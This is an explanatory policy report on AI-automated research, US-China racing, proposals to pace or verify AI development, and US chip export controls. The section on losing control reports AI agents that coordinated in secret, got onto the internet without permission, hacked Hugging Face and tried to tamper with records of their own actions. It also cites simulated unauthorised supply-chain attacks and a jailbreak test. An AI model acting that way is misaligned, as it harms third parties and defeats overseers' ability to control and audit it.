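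Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, and loses little if it hasn't. A defender works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon also admits that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defence safe enough to rely on.

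This favours a leader that attacks, at least for now. But a country can prepare for a decisive attack in ways that a company with neglected security does not. It can disconnect its most important systems, keep manual backups and accept some disruption in exchange for tighter security. Chan and colleagues note that in fields where defence has the advantage, gains in AI capability could improve stability. In cyber operations, the outcome may depend on whether the follower's weaker models can find most of the flaws that the leader's would exploit. No public test has measured this directly, although AISI or a similar institute could do so by having an older model secure a network before a newer one attacks it.

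### Losing control of the lead

A lead helps a government only if its AI systems do what it wants. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them.

They cite an incident from this summer, when OpenAI had set about 1,200 internal agents to work on cyber tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

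These systems were far less capable than the ones the leading country would have after 17 months of accelerating progress. A government planning a disarming attack would depend on the more advanced systems to find the targets, write the code and report honestly on whether the plan would work. If it could not verify their reports, it would be taking an extreme military risk by relying on software with a record of concealment.

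A pause for safety checks delays more progress when research is moving faster. At ten times today's pace, a five-week safety review would delay about as much progress as is now made in a year. If the leader in the six-month example stopped for three months to test its systems while the follower continued, it would lose half its lead. Amodei wants the US to have a lead partly so that it can slow down in this way. But a country that uses three months of its lead for safety testing cannot also use that time to pursue domination.

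A leading country that feared losing might skip the checks. This would preserve its nominal lead but increase the chance that nobody controlled the resulting AI. A rival that rushed to catch up would run the same risk, with less time to find its mistakes.

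## What strategies have governments and researchers proposed?

Researchers and companies have proposed four main responses to fully automated AI research: lengthening the American lead, threatening to sabotage any country that tries to pull far ahead, slowing domestic development, and agreeing on limits with China. The US government has mostly chosen to press ahead. It restricts chip exports, relies on a voluntary accord with AI companies, and has agreed with China on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government has announced a limit on how fast its companies may develop AI.

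### Why a close race can reduce caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Precautions slow a team down, so its position in the race is its capability minus s. The team in front wins, and its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

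A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. Teams don't mind who wins safely if e is 0, while at an e of 1 they consider another team's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader's advantage is Δ (delta). If the leader takes precautions s, the follower can overtake only by taking less than s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will overtake if:

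s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

A leader that wants to stay in front can therefore take precautions only up to Δ/e. The chance of disaster is whatever remains:

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead. Nobody can measure either quantity for real countries, so the percentages only illustrate how the two interact.

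The race is more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. In an example with two teams, e is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, both take every precaution, because cutting precautions would certainly make a win less safe and might not change who wins. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster averages about 42%, because a team that is slightly behind knows how much safety it must give up to get ahead.

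In the model, the winner takes everything, precautions always slow a team down, and teams cannot copy, sabotage or bargain with one another. A lead in AI research is unlikely to be that decisive, but teams that believe it is will behave much as they do in the model. Anthropic makes a similar argument without assuming that the winner takes everything. It says that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

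### Lengthening the lead

Anthropic wants the US to extend its AI lead over China to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. It proposes doing this by tightening US controls on compute, stopping Chinese developers from distilling American models, and speeding up the adoption of AI in democracies. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, which it thinks are most likely to succeed when the US is far ahead.

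Anthropic also doubts that Chinese leaders in the field would be as careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

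The strategy assumes that the US can tell how far ahead it is and that full automation will come late enough for tighter controls to have an effect. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. A six-month lead would have to double to reach the bottom of the target range. Recent test scores suggest that the lead is shrinking instead. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 15% on benchmarks early this year, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek's September release. Those percentages do not convert into months, and gaps shrink as scores approach a benchmark's maximum, but they give no sign that the lead is growing.

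Even a long lead over China would not make American companies cautious if they were racing one another. In the model, Δ is the distance to the nearest competitor, and Anthropic's nearest competitor is also American. The best reply is that the government can regulate both companies, and that a comfortable lead over China removes the main argument against doing so. Even then, a longer lead improves safety only if someone makes companies use the extra time to be careful. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* accordingly treats a longer lead as a way to gain time and bargaining power, and pairs it with diplomacy and better technology for verifying agreements.

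Pursuing a lead can also increase enmity. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that many American policymakers and think tanks believe whoever first reaches something like human-level general AI wins, and that this zero-sum view has helped lock the two countries into a struggle. In the model, if the US doubled its advantage from 0.25 to 0.5 but this also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would still be 50%.

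### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that saw a rival making a bid for dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project. It could start by spying and covertly corrupting training runs, then hack power plants and, as a last resort, bomb data centers.

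The paper argues that a rival has reason to act whether or not the project goes well. If the leading state keeps control of a superintelligent system, the rival faces domination, and if it loses control, everyone faces a catastrophe. In the racing model, a credible threat of sabotage removes the reward for going fast. A strategy based on this threat also depends less on keeping chips from China. The paper supports tight control of chips too, but mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors.

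Deterrence works only if the follower notices the bid in time. Satellite images can show a large data center, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or running automated researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that much of AI research could be automated without outsiders seeing it, because companies first use the relevant systems internally. Spies could learn more from employees than from satellites, and American companies publish some of the evidence themselves. But confirming a report and deciding to act on it takes time. In the earlier example of two countries six months apart, if the follower spent months 12 to 15 on these steps, the capability gap would grow from 10 months' worth of today's progress to 16.

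A red line is just as hard to set. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months. No single day in that period stood out as the time to attack. Sabotage might come too late if the line were full automation, but the leading American laboratories would already have crossed a line set at partial automation, and China's may have as well.

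Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centers away from cities. They also suggest that AI systems could carry out inspections without revealing trade secrets to the other side. Inspections would help with both visibility and red lines, but a country that admits inspectors has already accepted much of what an arms-control agreement would require.

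It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. A company can copy model weights to another site, so corrupting one training run might delay it by only weeks. Destroying the chips would cause a longer delay, but it could start a war between nuclear powers. The leader's models might also be able to find and fix the flaws a saboteur would exploit. And a government that wrongly believed its rival was about to pull far ahead could attack without cause. Chan and colleagues list pre-emptive action among the dangers of an intelligence explosion, whereas this strategy relies on the threat of such action. The strategy is best understood as a description of what frightened governments might do, and it is a poor plan unless they can see each other's research much better than they do now.

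### Slowing down at home

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. First, AI's contribution to its own development had made progress "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. Second, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

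Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use a pause now to study and fix real problems. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

The September plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has begun the first step with METR. Amodei still says a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

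#### The waiting period

November's follow-up essay proposes a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with a commitment that covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

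A fixed wait has more effect as progress accelerates. A 14-day wait adds 10% to the cycle if a new generation of models takes 140 days to develop, but doubles the cycle if automation cuts development to 14 days. The wait also limits how many times a year AI can go around the feedback loop, to at most four generations with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait. Ord argues that any such limit rules out a runaway to infinity, although 26 generations a year could still produce extremely fast progress.

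Much depends on what counts as a new model. A company could make many small improvements, none of them a significant advance, and put each one to work immediately. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect on the generous assumption that the wait covers every incremental improvement from January 2027. The AI Futures Project's model then gives these median delays, with wide uncertainty:

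| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, as proposed for law | about two months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, if kept up throughout the acceleration | about two weeks | about four weeks |

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the delay and that it helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lifland's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, so the security fixes may be worth more than the delay itself.

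#### Objections from both sides

Opponents of pacing say that China would use the time to catch up. On Lifland's numbers, a 60-to-90-day rule would shorten the US lead by about two months, which is half of a four-month lead but a sixth of a 12-month one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply that the US has other ways to hold China back and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei asks Congress to pass the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills to help hold China back.

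This reply is strong for a two-month delay but weak for a two-year one. Unless China also slowed down, gaining the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up all of the lead Anthropic is aiming for, and the current lead is smaller.

Other critics say the waiting periods are far too short. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. Even if AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, which Häggström calls an optimistic assumption, six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones, and thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Amodei says Anthropic may extend the 14 days, and that even a short delay stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor. The delay is useful as a trial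 of waiting periods, but 14 days is not enough to find and fix a serious flaw in a system more capable than any before it.

### Agreeing limits and checking them

If both countries slowed down together, neither would lose ground, but each would need to know that the other was complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

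A monitoring device might record samples of the data passing between chips. Inspectors could then rerun the company's declared work on a machine both sides trusted and check that it produced the same data. Combining several weak checks can make a violation much harder to hide. If six checks each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, and were independent of one another, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 95%. However, engineers have yet to build some of these technologies or test them against determined cheating.

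Large training runs would be the easiest to verify. Research is harder, since each of the small experiments Patel and Han used to measure progress in training data would take about seven hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and no inspector could find every experiment of that size. But a country running millions of automated researchers would still need a great many chips, so a limit on total compute for AI research would be easier to enforce than a ban on particular ideas. Lifland prefers such limits to rules that block a model when its capabilities outgrow its safeguards. Inspectors would still have to distinguish research from serving customers, but they could do so from inside the data center.

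#### Plan A

The AI Futures Project wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. "Plan A" is its proposal for such a deal. If negotiations failed and China's leadership seemed determined to race, the US would switch to "Plan B", under which it would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China and look for ways to slow China down.

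The project thinks that no company or country is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. It considers many years necessary, and the US lead is much shorter than that, so a slowdown by the US alone could not provide enough time. Plan A therefore depends less on the size of the lead than Amodei's approach does, but far more on verification.

By pausing first, the US would give up part of its lead before receiving anything in return. If China kept going, a four-month pause could eliminate a four-month lead. Lifland answers that the US could resume development if talks failed, and that the main danger is an AI nobody controls, whoever builds it. A short pause with a fixed end date would be a reasonable risk for someone who shares that view of the danger. A longer pause would need evidence that China was slowing too, so monitoring has to be ready before the pause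 begins.

Verifying an agreement could make a race more dangerous if the agreement later collapsed, because inspections might have revealed how far ahead each country was. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Ideally, monitoring would confirm that a data center was obeying the rules without revealing how capable its models were.

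### What Washington and Beijing have adopted

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies met to conclude the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Amodei, the accord also advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

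These commitments concern how companies check their work, and none limits how fast AI may improve itself. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding. Making it binding would matter most for access, because a limit on the speed of self-improvement would be unenforceable if nobody outside a company could see which models its researchers were using.

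#### The incident channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the proposal left out chip export controls. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, the United States and China agreed to create the alert channel and hold a regular AI dialogue, with the next round due in November.

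The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council on an "AI Dialogue". The difference could matter if the American term covered only the most advanced systems and the Chinese term covered all AI systems. Bessent also wanted to discuss pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over consequential decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

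By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. That danger is greatest for cyber incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because a government that had been hacked would have to decide quickly whether a rival state or a runaway program was responsible.

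#### Chinese positions

*Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, presents the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. According to China Daily, Xi told Trump in the talks that the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more, and called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi also said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Judging by official rhetoric alone, China is more receptive than the United States to talk of control.

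China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which is how Beijing regards American export controls on chips. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks, as a Commerce Ministry spokesperson confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so Beijing could easily ask for chips in return for limits on AI. Amodei's plan rules out that exchange because it would keep the controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety.

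Experts outside the two governments emphasise more modest steps. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). China Daily reported that Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow, suggested at a Brookings discussion that the two sides begin by sharing limited information about incidents. At the same discussion, James Andrew Lewis, an American expert who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was an unsuitable framework at this stage because the countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate.

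In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the US-China AI dialogue next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be real progress on ordinary products, but a company can use a model for research long before releasing it, or never release it at all. To cover automated research, the duties would have to begin when a company first uses a model internally. An alert system has a similar gap, because a laboratory could fully automate its research without causing a failure that either government would recognise as an incident.

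## What do US export controls restrict now?

Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a US licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if they know it will rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100s provide. Older rules already required a licence to send such chips to China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still considers applications to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, and Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts of compute abroad without a licence. BIS cites weapons, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation as reasons for its newest rule, but the argument about automated AI research comes from outside supporters of the controls.

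### How the rules measure a chip

US rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers processed

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP is almost the same. So a manufacturer can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed on longer numbers.

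TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a language model, because the chip has to keep reading the model's weights as it produces text. TPP is therefore a better guide to how well a chip can train models than to how well it can run automated researchers. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of only 2,368 but more memory bandwidth than an H100.

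### From the first rule to the AI Diffusion Rule

The first rule, issued in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which processed data as fast as the H100 but exchanged it with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

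A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the data-exchange test, so the H800 needed a licence too. The revision also covered some less powerful chips and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia responded again with the H20, which has a TPP just below 2,400, one of the new thresholds.

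Controls on chipmaking equipment also began in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended them in December 2024 to more machines, including some that foreign companies make with American technology. Equipment controls take longer to have an effect than chip controls because they limit what Chinese factories can produce in later years, so they would matter more if full automation were a decade away than if it arrived in 2028.

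The broadest chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came in the last days of the Biden administration. Known as the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with easier terms for close allies. It also controlled the weights of some advanced models, but BIS has since removed that control. Companies generally had to comply by 15 May 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

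As a side effect, that decision created an opening for Chinese-headquartered companies to receive advanced chips outside China, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. BIS closed the opening about a year later in its guidance on subsidiaries. It is unclear how many chips these companies received in the meantime, and the guidance did not require data centers to stop using them.

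### Selling H20s and H200s to China

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell even the H20 in China. Nvidia said in July that officials had assured it of licences, and in August President Trump confirmed a deal giving the government 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200, in return for 25% of the revenue.

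The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the H200 decision in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews license applications case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies because it has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 doesn't qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

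The licences have conditions besides the laboratory test in the US. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of its shipments to customers for use in the US. The buyer must also have procedures to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

Under the volume cap, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 H200s to China if it had shipped a million for use in the US. Together, those 500,000 chips would have about 660 times the computing power at which the November rule starts to restrict rentals.

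Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the policy in a statement, saying that H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The policy fits the view of people who expect gradual change and want Chinese developers to keep relying on American chips. It is hard to reconcile with the belief that full automation will soon give one country a lasting lead, because H200s can also train and run automated researchers.

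### The rule of November 2026

Before November, a Chinese company could rent chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and repeated this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, describes the new rule as narrowing that exemption without entirely overturning it. BIS now controls the supply of chips a data center uses to provide the service.

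#### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country to have a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain customers. The requirement applies wherever the data center is located.

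In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. BIS also expects data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. A supplier that never asked who would rent the chips would therefore have a weak claim that it didn't know.

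These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Iran and North Korea. A Beijing developer that rents through a subsidiary in Singapore is therefore still covered.

The rule also covers later changes of use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the example of a data center that receives its chips for European customers and begins serving a Chinese company a year later. The data center would then need a licence if the service exceeded the threshold, even if its current owner had no part in the original purchase. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the licence requirement, because BIS has ruled out the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of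 controlled American parts.

#### The threshold

A volume of computing power is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

A data center using B200s would reach the threshold with about 330.

BIS counts the combined computing power of "linked data centers" toward the limit, so operators cannot avoid it just by spreading chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and it sees the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for public comment.

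#### Five added countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries higher than normal. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). These companies still need a licence if they rent too much compute to Chinese customers.

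The two requirements can therefore apply separately or together. Suppose a data center in Malaysia buys 2,000 H100s and rents some of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing AI developer, its only customer from an embargoed country:

| Headquarters of data center's owner | H100s rented to the subsidiary | Licence for shipping to Malaysia | Licence for the Chinese customer |
|---|---|---|---|
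| Malaysia | 700 | Needed | Not needed |
| Malaysia | 1,000 | Needed | Needed |
| United States | 700 | Exempt, with reports | Not needed |
| United States | 1,000 | Exempt, with reports | Needed |

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, which have to wait for a licence to buy the same chips. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries.

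Malaysia cannot waive an American licence requirement, but US officials may need its help to find out where chips have gone. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tougher licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. It can also add to the list of five countries.

#### Chips made to order

A Chinese company could also design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this in January 2025 by creating a presumption that certain advanced processors exported by a factory or packaging company are restricted data-center chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes three ways an exporter can overcome this presumption, involving an approved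 chip designer, an approved packaging company or an authorised designer that meets set criteria.

The November rule gives designers that are neither approved nor authorised fewer options, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based. BIS wants to oversee companies from certain countries that order advanced chips from factories in third countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern in South Korea that Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packaging companies will suffer. Both had used the approved-packager route to process orders from third-country designers quickly. The rule narrows that route to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies.

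#### Deadlines

The rule took effect on publication, before the public could comment. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual advance notice (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still revise the rule in response.

Data centers that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for data centers that need to buy new chips every year but weaker for those that already have all they want. Morrison Foerster finds some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so some operators may challenge them.

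### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The threshold, equivalent to 758 H100s, is far smaller than a frontier training cluster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about 130 times the threshold, and the largest clusters have grown a lot since. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, or more than ten years on 758 H100s. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer operations than that, but even a run a tenth as large would take about a year on 758 H100s.

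Without a licence, a Chinese company could still rent enough compute to train a model that would have been close to the frontier at the end of 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, about 2.7 times the threshold, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. At the same efficiency, 758 H100s could complete the same training run in about five months.

Experiments of the size that Patel and Han used take about seven H100-hours each, so 758 H100s could run about 2,600 of them a day. A laboratory could do useful work under the threshold if small experiments are enough to advance AI research, but 758 chips are far too few if researchers need experiments close to the size of the best models.

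A customer might also rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated data centers. As long as nobody networked the sites to work as a unified whole, each would appear to stay below the threshold. This arrangement would suit automated researchers, who can work separately and share only code and results. It would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

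### What the rule leaves out

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show users, are exempt regardless of size. BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. But the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model, so a data center would need to know what its customer was running as well as who the customer was.

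The rule also appears not to cover data centers in the US. The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and an American cloud company does none of these when it buys chips and installs them in the US. This gap is less serious than the one BIS has closed, because a Chinese company renting those chips would be using machines within reach of American courts and inspectors.

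The rule does not affect chips that Chinese companies already have or that they design and make in China. BIS may also grant licences for remote access. It will review applications case by case, including for chips such as the B200 that it would normally refuse to let China buy. The effect on Chinese developers therefore depends heavily on how many licences BIS grants and on what terms.

### The official reasons

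Early in the rule, BIS warns that Chinese companies with access to large amounts of compute could train and run advanced models for military and intelligence work. Its examples include more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage and cyber disruption, "algorithmic theft, and weaponized disinformation". This explanation does not mention AI systems doing AI research, an intelligence explosion or a decisive advantage.

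Political supporters have also described the danger in more general terms. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying the rule "will help protect America's lead in the AI race". People could agree with that whether they believe automated research will decide the race or care only about drones or market share.

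Anthropic and others defend these controls as a way to keep China from automating AI research first, but the government has not given that reason in its explanation of the rule. This also affects how the controls are designed. A rule aimed at automated research would probably count all the compute a company could use for experiments and running AI researchers, wherever it was, while the November rule sets a limit for each data center or linked group.

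The controls may still slow automated research in China. BIS explicitly mentions running models as well as training them, and running models would include running automated researchers. A developer that loses access to 10,000 rented H100s can no longer use them for research, whatever BIS's reason for the restriction.

### Who wrote the rule

BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, directed the work on the rule and wrote it. This is unusual for a technical regulation that BIS will have to administer. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

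Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said Commerce was finalising the rule. Both accounts could be true if the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text and Commerce prepared it for publication. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also proposed the AI incident channel to China, so his department has worked on both cooperation with China and limits on China's access to chips.

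### Bills in Congress

All the chip controls described here are regulations, which an administration can change without a vote in Congress. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months before the next administration stopped it. Supporters of tighter controls want Congress to write some of these controls into law.

Three of the bills they favour had not become law when Amodei urged Congress in November to pass them:

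- **The Chip Security Act** would require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location.
- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with major arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026.
- **The MATCH Act** would press allies that make chipmaking equipment, such as Japan and the Netherlands, to adopt controls like those of the US.

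A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in January 2026. It would give BIS explicit authority over remote access itself, whereas the November rule limits remote access through the supply of chips. That authority could cover data centers in the US and data centers that already have all the chips they need.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over individual deals, so it would change the most if the government kept approving H200 sales. The Chip Security Act would do more to enforce existing rules. Verifying a chip's location would help catch smugglers, but it would not show who was using a chip that was still in its registered data center in Malaysia.

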